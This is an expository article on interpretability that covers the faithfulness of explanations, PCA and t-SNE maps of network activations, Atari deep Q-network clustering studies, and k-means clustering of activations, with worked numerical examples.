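# Clustering a neural network's representations, and training networks to explain themselves in words

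## What it means for a summary of a network to be faithful

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples and correcting it little by little. People design the procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers almost never understand those rules either. Interpretability research tries to explain the rules in terms a person can follow. Computing a single answer can take billions of arithmetic steps, so any such explanation is a summary, and researchers have to check whether it is true of the computation.

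### Layers, activations and the tools for studying them

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write a deep network as a chain of functions, f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x))). Each function is a layer, which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for one input is an activation. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation per token. Researchers usually call an activation an embedding when they use it as a stand-in for the input, for instance to measure how alike two photos are.

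An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Clustering sorts such points into groups whose members are closer to each other than to points in other groups, according to a distance measure the researcher chooses.

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron (one position in the list) that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. One hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. To undo the overlap, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The sum does not reproduce the activation exactly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an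 experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

An attribution heatmap gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method is occlusion, which covers part i of a photo x, runs the network f again and records how much the output drops, R_i = f(x) − f(x with part i covered). Other methods use the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes as each input number changes.

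Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This makes it possible to train a network to produce explanations even when nobody has a set of correct ones for it to copy. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to an activation while the network runs, without changing the weights, and looks at how the output changes.

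### Two ways to summarise a network

One way to summarize a network is to cluster its inputs. The method takes an activation or a heatmap for each input, usually compresses it, and then groups the inputs into clusters. A person then examines the members of each cluster to work out what they have in common. The result covers thousands of inputs at once, but it doesn't describe the network until someone names the clusters.

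The other way is to have a network, called an explainer, write the account one case at a time. Given an input and the output that followed, it writes an explanation, which is text about why the input led to that output. Given an activation, it writes a description, which is text about what the activation encodes. The explainer may be a copy of the network it explains or a different network. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), for example, presents a single language model that describes activations from several other models. In its tests, the explainer receives a question and a converted activation, but not the text that produced the activation, so it can answer correctly only by using the activation or guessing. Well-written text does not show that an explainer gains from such a view of the internals (privileged access).

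### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", so it depends on the summary and its reader, not on the network. Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an explainer trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing in the training ties that reason to the model's decision. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. An explanation that the image shows a fish because of the fingers would be faithful, but most readers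 would think the explanation was a mistake.

The danger comes mostly from false explanations that people believe. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but convincing explanations create unsupported confidence.

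*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes these two qualities from a third, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

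### A cow on grass

Suppose a classifier scores each photo from 0 to 1 for "cow". Its high scores depend mainly on grass, because most cows in its training photos stood in fields. It gives a photo of a horned cow in a meadow a score of 0.95.

A researcher collects a late layer's activations for a few thousand photos and clusters them. The cow in the meadow falls into a group with other cows in fields, several sheep, a horse and one empty pasture. Cows on beaches are grouped elsewhere, with photos of the seaside. Anyone looking through the first group would name it "green fields". If the collection had contained only cows on grass, without the sheep or the empty pasture, the name "cows" would have fitted just as well. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study that shows how much such names depend on the collection. People gave the same direction in a language model's activations very different meanings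 when the examples came from different datasets. Even when the name is right, the cluster shows only that the activation encodes grass, and a later layer might ignore that information.

Now an explainer writes, "This is a cow because it has horns." The animal does have horns, and a person might well point to them. As a statement about the photo the sentence is correct, which makes it easy to accept, but as a statement about the classifier it is false. Checking the sentence against the photo will never bring this out. Changing the photo will:

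| Photo | Score for "cow" | If horns were the reason | If grass were the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horned cow in a meadow | 0.95 | high | high |
| Horns painted out | 0.94 | low | high |
| Grass replaced by sand | 0.30 | high | low |
| Cow removed, meadow left | 0.80 | low | high |

Each changed photo is a counterfactual. Painting out the horns is enough to show that the explainer's sentence is unfaithful, and replacing the grass shows that the sentence should have mentioned the grass.

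Real classifiers behave similarly. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photos through a commercial image service, which labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore but no animal. They also trained a classifier on photos from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of animal photos from camera sites it had seen in training and 41% from new sites. Cropping the photos to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites with most of the background gone, so scenery cannot be the whole reason for the failure.

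### Four kinds of test

Four kinds of test recur in research on clusters and on written accounts:

- Planting a known cause: researchers arrange the training data or the network so that they know what its outputs depend on, and check whether the summary names it.
- Intervening on the network: they change an input or an activation and check whether the output changes as the summary implies.
- Predicting its outputs: they check whether an observer who has the summary predicts the network's outputs better than one who does not (simulatability).
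- Comparing with another tool: they apply a second method that works differently and check whether the two agree.

### Why no test has the true explanation to compare with

Researchers can print out every weight and activation in a network, but nobody has a correct account in human terms to compare a summary against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply labels of "faithful" and "unfaithful" to train or test on. Asking people to rate explanations only measures plausibility, which can be badly misleading. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a Fourier transform (a way of breaking numbers down into waves), which researchers understood only in retrospect.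 Raters would probably have found an explanation about carrying digits more plausible.

Planting a cause comes closest to providing an answer key, but it takes care because a network may not use the planted cause. Even if every cow in the training photos stood on grass, the network may not rely on grass. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. The dataset's makers therefore took the background to be the true cause, but a network trained on it could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animals alone.

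Zhou and colleagues first destroy the other clues. Each photo keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. At r = 0.5 the original content carries no information about the label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time. They then add a mark, such as a watermark, to exactly those photos whose new label is positive. A network that scores far above 50% must be using the mark. They trained 100 networks this way, with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them passed 95% accuracy. A correct heatmap should put nearly all its weight on the altered region, but none of the five heatmap methods did so consistently. The best of them, SHAP, averaged 69% where the region covered 40% of the photo, and a random heatmap would have scored 40% there. The experiment establishes this only for networks trained with a planted mark, though it is reasonable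 to infer that the methods are also unreliable for networks trained on ordinary photos.

Planted causes can also be used to test faithfulness metrics. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited facts in language models so that, for example, one copy treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one is unfaithful to the other. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance. Across four tasks and two fairly small models, all seven metrics tested often failed to beat chance. This result depends on the edits having changed the reasons behind the answers, which Zaman and Srivastava examined separately. The explanations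 in the main experiments were synthetic and written to match the edits.

Interventions can be used without planting a cause, but their results still have to be interpreted. Suppose the meadow photo also shows a fence, and the classifier has learned to count fences as well. Blanking out the grass now leaves the score at 0.95, because the classifier can rely on the fence instead. Two common measures then give different answers about whether the grass or the animal is the better explanation. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the named part remains, and should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named part is deleted, and should be large. With the scores from the table, the grass does better on sufficiency, with 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 compared with 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 for the animal. The animal does better on comprehensiveness, with 0.15 compared with 0 for the grass.

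*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals occur between these two measures, and between each of them and a third. It concludes that the general requirement of faithfulness is not fully specified. For example, "because of the grass" might mean that the grass is enough to produce the answer, or that the answer would change without it. A tester has to decide which meaning to test before measuring anything.

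An edited photo may also look unlike anything in the training data, so that the score drops because of the editing itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be valid, which for masking means that the model was trained on masked inputs.

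An explanation can predict a network's outputs and still be wrong. "Because it is a farm photo" would help an observer guess the cow classifier's outputs quite well, since farms have grass, but it would be the wrong reason. Asking a language model to explain itself can also disturb the behaviour under study. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that it can lower the model's accuracy, and argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit such self-explanations. If two tools give different accounts of a network, at least one account is wrong or incomplete, but the tools may also agree because they share an error.

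Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful. A summary leaves things out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it differs from the network. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs a summary is faithful enough to use. The explanation "because of the grass" may work well for photos taken outdoors but be useless for a photo of a cow in a barn.

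## Compressing activations into a map

A late layer of even a small network produces hundreds of numbers for each input, and a study may collect a hundred thousand such activations. Nobody can see groups in a table of that size, so researchers compress each activation into a shorter list of numbers, often only two, and plot it as a point on a map. Compression also makes clustering faster and can remove noise. But it also discards information, so a group that stands out on the map may not stand out among the original activations.

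### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original coordinates with fewer coordinates that keep as much of the variation as possible. It subtracts the average activation μ from every activation x and finds the direction along which the resulting points spread out most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The compact representation is z = Wᵀ(x − μ), where the columns of W are the directions kept, so each number in z is the activation's position along one of them.

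This projection can only shrink distances. Two activations that are far apart on a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the original space, but two that are close together on the plot may differ along a direction that PCA dropped. Keeping only two directions can hide clusters. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) plots ten round clouds of points from a high-dimensional space, with centres half a cloud's radius apart. In two dimensions, PCA merges them into a single mass, while t-SNE shows them as separate groups.

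### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, or t-SNE. Instead of projecting the points, it looks for an arrangement on the map in which each point has roughly the same neighbours as before.

It starts by turning distances between activations into affinities, which measure how strongly one point counts as another's neighbour. For activations x_i and x_j,

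p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here ‖x_i − x_j‖² is the squared distance between the two activations, and exp is the exponential function, so the affinity falls quickly with distance. The denominator sums over every other point k, which makes the affinities from point i add up to 1. The width σ_i sets how far point i's neighbourhood reaches. The user controls it through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. For each point, the algorithm picks the σ_i that makes the entropy of the affinities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) equal the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. It then averages the affinities in the two directions and divides by the number of points, n, to get P_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, so that all the P_ij add up to 1.

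Each activation x_i also gets a position y_i on the map, with its own affinities:

Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

The sum runs over all pairs of different points k and l. This formula comes from Student's t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly than the exponential. At a distance of 3, for example, 1/(1 + 3²) is 0.1, while exp(−3²/2) is about 0.01. A point in a space with hundreds of dimensions can have far more roughly equidistant neighbours than would fit around it on a flat map, so using the exponential on the map would make t-SNE crowd the points into the middle. The slower decline lets t-SNE place moderately distant points far apart with little penalty.

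The algorithm then moves the y_i to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_{i≠j} P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

This loss is zero when every Q_ij equals P_ij and positive otherwise. It penalizes separating close neighbours more than putting distant points together, so t-SNE mainly keeps neighbours together. A pair of close neighbours that the map has separated, with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair of distant points that the map has put together, with P = 0.01 and Q = 0.1, adds −0.02. This second mistake raises the total loss only because the Q_ij must add up to 1, which leaves less affinity for other pairs.

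The points usually start at random positions near the centre. At each step, points with high P_ij attract each other and all points repel each other. For the first steps, the software multiplies every P_ij by a constant, which pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move. This is called early exaggeration. The result depends on the starting positions. In Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, even points along a simple line come out tangled, because parts of the line get stuck behind each other.

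### Maps of a game-playing network

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) used both methods to study deep Q-networks playing three Atari games. A deep Q-network takes recent screen images as input and estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action, with later rewards counting for less. It normally plays the action with the highest estimate. Clustering the screens by appearance could group situations that call for different actions, because such situations can look similar. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a few pixels show whether the player has picked up a diver. Surfacing with a diver refills the oxygen, but surfacing without one costs a life.

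The researchers let each trained network play and recorded its last hidden layer, the one just before the action values. This gave 120,000 game states with 512 numbers each. They used PCA to reduce the 512 numbers to 50, then a faster, approximate version of t-SNE to reduce those 50 to two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), a follow-up study, gives the t-SNE settings as a perplexity of 30 and 3,000 steps.

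Zahavy and colleagues first found clusters by hand. They wrote code to extract facts about each state, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level, and coloured the map by one fact at a time. Clicking a point showed its screen image and an attribution heatmap. They drew arrows between successive states to show how play moved across the map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. Three clusters held states in which the network was digging a tunnel on the left, and once play entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Other clusters held states with the tunnel open, sorted by whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel.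 The network gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel, which suggests that the activations reflect what is likely to happen next as well as what the screen looks like.

The Seaquest map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. Yet carrying a diver didn't raise the network's value estimates, and some heatmaps suggested that the network confused divers with enemies. The network never collected more than two divers, although the game's large bonus requires six. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. In Pacman, the clusters followed the number of bricks left to eat and the player's location, and the network collected the four bonus bricks in a regular order. It gave lower value estimates to states with a valuable bonus box on screen than to other states. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this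 to the training procedure, which capped every reward at 1 and so hid how much the box was worth.

### From clusters to a simplified policy

Finding clusters by hand is slow, and Baram and colleagues concede that the original claim to have seen distinct skills had no quantitative support, so they automated the process. They treated each state as a point whose three coordinates were its two positions on the t-SNE map and the network's value estimate. They grouped these points with a variant of k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. The variant also considers the states just before and after each one, so successive moments tend to share a cluster. Each cluster becomes a state in a simplified model of the network's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and each move between clusters counts as a skill. The model records how often each move occurs,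 how long it takes and how much reward it brings.

The researchers tried 15 to 25 clusters and several window lengths, and chose the model that did best on four measures of simplicity and fit. The Breakout model recovered most of the structure they had found by hand, including the tunnel. Each cluster led to only a few others, which they took as a sign of well-defined skills. The small number of connections is partly a result of the method, which ignored very short visits to a cluster and removed moves between clusters with a probability below 0.1. An earlier version in Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), *Visualizing Dynamics*, also picked the best of 160 runs by how predictable the next cluster was.

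They checked the model in several ways. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better. The values computed from the simplified model closely matched the network's own estimates. In most clusters, games that more often followed the move the model rated best also earned more reward. Finally, they used the model to spot games that were going badly. They estimated one set of move probabilities from the highest-scoring games and another from the lowest-scoring ones, and stopped a new game once its moves fitted the low-scoring set better. Baram and colleagues give these average scores over 60 games:

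| Game | All games | Games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The last test is the most informative, because its predictions are about games the researchers had not used to build the model. It shows that the sequence of clusters carries information about how well a game is going, though much less in Pacman. The higher averages come from leaving out games, not from better play by the network. The comparison with random clusters is easy to pass, since almost any method that keeps successive states together would beat a random grouping. The match in values is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the value estimate was one of the three coordinates used for clustering.

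All of these tests compare the model with records of play. They don't test whether the groups on the map are also groups among the 512-number activations. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that artifacts of the clustering method carry over into the skills. To read a cluster on such a map as a fact about the network, someone has to accept two premises:

1. States that are close together on the map have similar activations.
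2. The network treats states with similar activations alike.

### Does closeness on the map mean similar activations?

Several theorems support trusting t-SNE when the data has clear clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger assume that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity P_ij of at least 1/(10nm), where m is the number of points in the cluster. They prove that, with suitable settings, each cluster then shrinks into a small ball on the map during early exaggeration. Their proof doesn't rule out two balls landing in the same place, though they consider this extremely unlikely.

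Arora and colleagues close this gap under stricter conditions. Each cluster has a typical squared distance b between its points. Squared distances within the cluster must be at least b/(1 + γ), where the number γ sets how far below b they can fall, and every point must have at least 51% of its cluster within squared distance b. Squared distances between two clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their b values. No cluster may be much smaller than average. With suitable settings, t-SNE then has at least a 99% chance of producing a map on which every point is at least twice as far from points in other clusters as from points in its own.

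Real data often fails these conditions. The theorem requires the number of clusters to be well below the fifth root of n, which is about 10 for 120,000 game states, so it doesn't cover the Atari models with 15 to 25 clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the assumptions on several datasets known to have clear clusters. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of pairs within a cluster violated Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on every dataset they tested it on, whatever the value of γ. They also found five large datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. On the three they examined further, a different method revealed the clusters, even though its maps scored worse on t-SNE's loss. This suggests that the problem is the loss itself rather than a failure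 to minimize it.

The guarantees show that clustered data gives a clustered map, but someone reading a finished map needs to know whether a clustered map implies clustered data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the reader cannot infer from the map how strongly the data is clustered.

In a small example, points A and B form one group, and C and D form another. The squared distance is 1 within each group and 9 between groups. With σ = 1, the terms for A are exp(−1/2) = 0.607 for B and exp(−9/2) = 0.011 for each of C and D. Dividing each term by their sum, 0.629, gives affinities of 0.965 for B and 0.018 for each of C and D.

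Adding 1,000 to every squared distance turns 1 and 9 into 1,001 and 1,009. Every term in the formula shrinks by the same factor, since exp(−(d² + 1000)/2) = exp(−500) · exp(−d²/2), and this factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The same happens for any other σ, so the perplexity setting leads to the same σ as before. The affinities and the loss therefore don't change, and both datasets have the same best maps.

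| | Original points | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between groups | 9 | 1,009 |
| Affinity from A to B | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Affinity from A to C | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |

The silhouette score in the last row measures how well separated the clusters are. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. The score ranges from −1 to 1. In the original data, a point is three times as far from the other group as from its own, so its score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. After the change, the distances are √1009 = 31.76 to the other group and √1001 = 31.64 to its own, a difference of 0.4%.

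Bergam and colleagues prove the general result by the same cancellation, and also show that points with the enlarged distances always exist. Multiplying all distances by a constant makes no difference to t-SNE either. By combining the two operations, they can turn any dataset with a positive silhouette score into one whose score is as close to zero as they like, with exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps. They tried this on measurements of 2,638 single cells, and the map of the weakly clustered copy was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

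This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees. Linderman and Steinerberger state their assumption in terms of affinities, which the added constant doesn't change. Arora and colleagues' separation condition becomes easier to meet as γ gets smaller. If larger groups had distances of 1,001 within each group and 1,009 between groups, all distances within a group would be identical, so γ could be arbitrarily small. Separation would only require γ log n to be at most 8/1001, or about 0.008, so the groups would still be well separated under that definition.

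How much this matters for a real map depends on the data. An exact copy of this kind needs n − 1 dimensions, so the 120,000 Atari activations, which have only 512 dimensions, cannot be one. Running PCA first also breaks the exact equality. But Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different silhouette scores when they tested 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even be useful, because noise spread over many dimensions has roughly that effect. In the example, each point is still closer to its own group than to the other, so the map gets the order of the distances right, but it is not a reliable guide to the size of the gap.

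Outliers pose a more direct problem. A point's affinities to the others add up to 1 however far away it is, so t-SNE always pulls it towards some of them. Bergam and colleagues prove that no finished map of a large dataset can show a point separated from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if that diameter is below 1), however extreme the point was in the data. In their experiments the gap was rarely above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of them apart. The first premise fails here, because points that are close on the map are far apart in the data. Someone looking for a rare and unusual internal state of a network could miss it in the same way.

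A few badly placed points can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. With so many dimensions, that point was the nearest neighbour of most others, and adding it destroyed the two-group pattern on the map. When they repeated the test with a language model's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 such points roughly halved the map's silhouette score, while adding 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters looking intact.

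### Does the network treat similar activations alike?

In the last hidden layer, similar activations produce similar action values. Each action's value is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the activation plus a constant, so if two activations x and x′ are a distance d apart, the action's value differs between them by at most d times the length of its weight vector. Similar activations can still lead to different actions, because the network picks the action with the highest value. If moving left is worth 2.00 and moving right 1.99, a tiny change in the activation can reverse the choice, although by the network's estimates the choice makes little difference.

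At earlier layers the argument is much weaker, since the layers that follow may amplify a small difference or discard a large one. Even at the last layer, two clusters can be far apart in activation space and still have similar value estimates, because distance counts all 512 numbers equally, while the weights may give some of them almost no influence. The Seaquest clusters with and without a diver are close to an example. Having a diver didn't raise the value estimates, but the network went up for air when it had one and otherwise stayed just below the surface.

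A researcher can test this premise by comparing the action values within a cluster, or by replacing one state's activation with another from the same cluster and checking whether the chosen action changes. The checks on the Atari models do not include this replacement test.

### Checks in the original space

The safest approach is to cluster the full activations, or a PCA reduction that keeps most of their variation, and use the t-SNE map only to display the result. If the groups came from the map, the silhouette score should still be computed on the activations. In the worked example, this gives 0.67 for one dataset and 0.004 for the other, a difference the map cannot show. A low score does not prove that there are no groups, because distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal. Comparing it with the scores of randomly assigned groups of the same sizes helps distinguish a weak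 pattern from no pattern.

Bergam and colleagues also use two kinds of picture. One is a shaded table of the distances between all points, sorted by cluster, in which strong clusters appear as distinct blocks. The other is a dendrogram, a tree that joins the closest points first and then joins groups. The height of each join shows how far apart the groups were. In the weakly clustered copy of the cell data, the tree kept its branching pattern, but the joins differed much less in height.

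To find outliers, a careful user checks each point's distance to its nearest neighbours before compression and compares the t-SNE map with a PCA plot. Repeating t-SNE with other starting positions and perplexities, and with a few points removed, shows which groups depend on those choices, but a group that appears every time may still be weak. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using t-SNE and spectral clustering to confirm each other, because t-SNE's early exaggeration can behave much like spectral clustering, which groups points through their network of neighbours.

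## Clusters of activations and the concepts read from them

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, clustered the activations of a small language network and found that nouns and verbs fell into separate clusters. He had trained the network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", using a vocabulary of 29 words. The network received each word as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and zeros elsewhere. These lists were all equally far apart, so they contained no information about meaning or grammar. Along with each word, the network received its own previous activation, which carried information about earlier words.

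After training, Elman ran the sentences through the network again and saved the 150-number activation for each of about 27,000 word occurrences. He averaged the activations for each word and built a dendrogram from the 29 averages. The tree had one branch for verbs and one for nouns. The verbs divided by whether they take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals.

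Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. Each activation depends partly on the preceding words, and nouns and verbs follow different words, so the averages for two nouns would be similar anyway. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual activations. He reports that the tree stayed the same and that no occurrence of a word fell into another word's branch.

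Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in fresh sentences, without training the network further. "Zog" took the same place in the tree as "man" had. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so this position must have come from the preceding words. That fits his view that context supplies much of a word's meaning, but Plate's averaging effect could also explain the position.

### What k-means computes

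Elman's method builds a tree, while k-means, the most common alternative, sorts activations into a fixed number of groups. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K. The algorithm then looks for K centres μ_k, and an assignment of the activations x_i to them, that make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σ_i Σ_k δ_ik ‖x_i − μ_k‖²

Here δ_ik is 1 if activation i belongs to cluster k and 0 otherwise, so J adds up the squared distance from each activation to the centre of its own cluster. The algorithm starts with K guesses for the centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Every activation then lies at least as close to its own centre as to any other. But the clusters may have no gaps between them, because k-means also divides a single uniform cloud of points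 into K clusters.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each photo, one that rises with the amount of grass and one that differs between cows and sheep. Four photos have these activations: cow in a meadow (6, 2), sheep in a meadow (6, 0), cow on a beach (0, 2) and sheep on a beach (0, 0). Grouping them by scenery puts the centres at (6, 1) and (0, 1). Each photo is then 1 away from its centre, so the sum of squared distances, J, is 4. Grouping them by animal puts the centres at (3, 2) and (3, 0). Each photo is then 3 away from its centre, so J is 36.

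| Grouping | J | J after multiplying the animal number by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All four photos together | 40 | 136 |
| Meadow and beach | 4 | 100 |
| Cows and sheep | 36 | 36 |
| Best grouping into three | 2 | 18 |
| Each photo alone | 0 | 0 |

With K = 2, k-means should group the photos by scenery. If the animal number were five times larger, it should group them by animal, although the layer would hold the same information. The result also depends on the starting centres. If they are (3, 2) and (3, 0), every photo is nearest to the centre for its own animal, and the algorithm stops at J = 36 without reaching the better grouping by scenery. Researchers usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the grouping with the lowest J.

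Minimizing J can't determine the number of clusters, K, because the lowest possible J never rises as K grows and reaches zero when every photo has its own cluster. The silhouette score can help with choosing K. It is 0.68 for the meadow and beach clusters and 0.33 for the best grouping into three, if a photo alone in its cluster is scored as 0.

### How the choices change the answer

The choice of layer has a large effect on the clusters. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) grouped the activations of the image classifier VGG-16 at different positions in an image into eight clusters at each of several layers. For a street scene, the clusters at layer 17 followed edges, colours and textures, and the outline of a round traffic sign was split among four clusters. At layer 31, one cluster covered a streetcar, another traffic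 signs and lights, and a third a small street lamp.

In *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) show that the choice of K can affect whether an object appears separate from its surroundings. They clustered positions in a photo of a person in front of a car, using a network whose training categories included cars but not people. With ten clusters the person's outline appeared, but with five the person merged with the objects behind them. Someone who tried only five might have concluded that the network did not distinguish the person. With a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photos, the outline appeared with either number.

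As a control that bears on Plate's worry, they also clustered the activations of an untrained network. For each photo they picked the cluster that best matched an object people had marked with a box, and counted a success if the two overlapped by more than half. On one standard set of photos, a network trained on ImageNet succeeded 68.7% of the time, the same network with random weights 45.2%, and a network trained on chest X-rays 42.8%. Using the boxes to choose the best cluster raises all these figures, but the comparison is still fair. Much of the match between clusters and objects comes from the photos themselves, and only the gap between the trained and untrained networks is evidence of learning.

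### Do clusters recover known subclasses?

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested how well clusters of activations match categories that the network never received as labels. They trained networks on ImageNet photos to predict only broad classes such as "bird" or "furniture", each of which had four subclasses. They then clustered the activations of new photos within each broad class and compared the clusters with the subclasses.

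One measure is purity, the share of photos that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. In a first comparison on VGG-16, k-means reached a purity of 0.36 to 0.37 on three datasets. With four equally common subclasses, putting all the photos in one cluster would score 0.25, so the clusters recovered little of the subclass structure. Ward linkage, which builds a tree by joining the groups whose merger adds least to J, did about as well as k-means, but joining groups by the distance between their closest members scored only 0.27.

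Clusters with low purity can still be meaningful, since they may follow a property other than the labels. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 mailing lists and got a purity of only 45%. But two messages from different lists were in the same cluster because both contained words about legal evidence, which is a sensible reason to group them.

The kind of subclass mattered much more in Nguyen and Kornblith's tests. When they assigned subclasses to broad classes at random, so that one class might contain unrelated things, the clusters matched the subclasses far better. They suggest this is because a network can recognise four kinds of bird by features that all birds share, but needs separate features for four unrelated objects. Clustering is therefore best at finding groups that the network had to handle separately to do its task.

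The type of network also seemed to matter. Clusters from a vision transformer (ViT), which treats a photo as a sequence of patches, matched the subclasses less well than clusters from ResNet-50, which applies small filters across the whole photo. Nguyen and Kornblith describe the two as performing similarly, but in their results the ViT reached 81.3% accuracy on the broad classes and ResNet-50 reached 92.2%. The difference in clustering may therefore come from how well each network learned the task rather than from its design.

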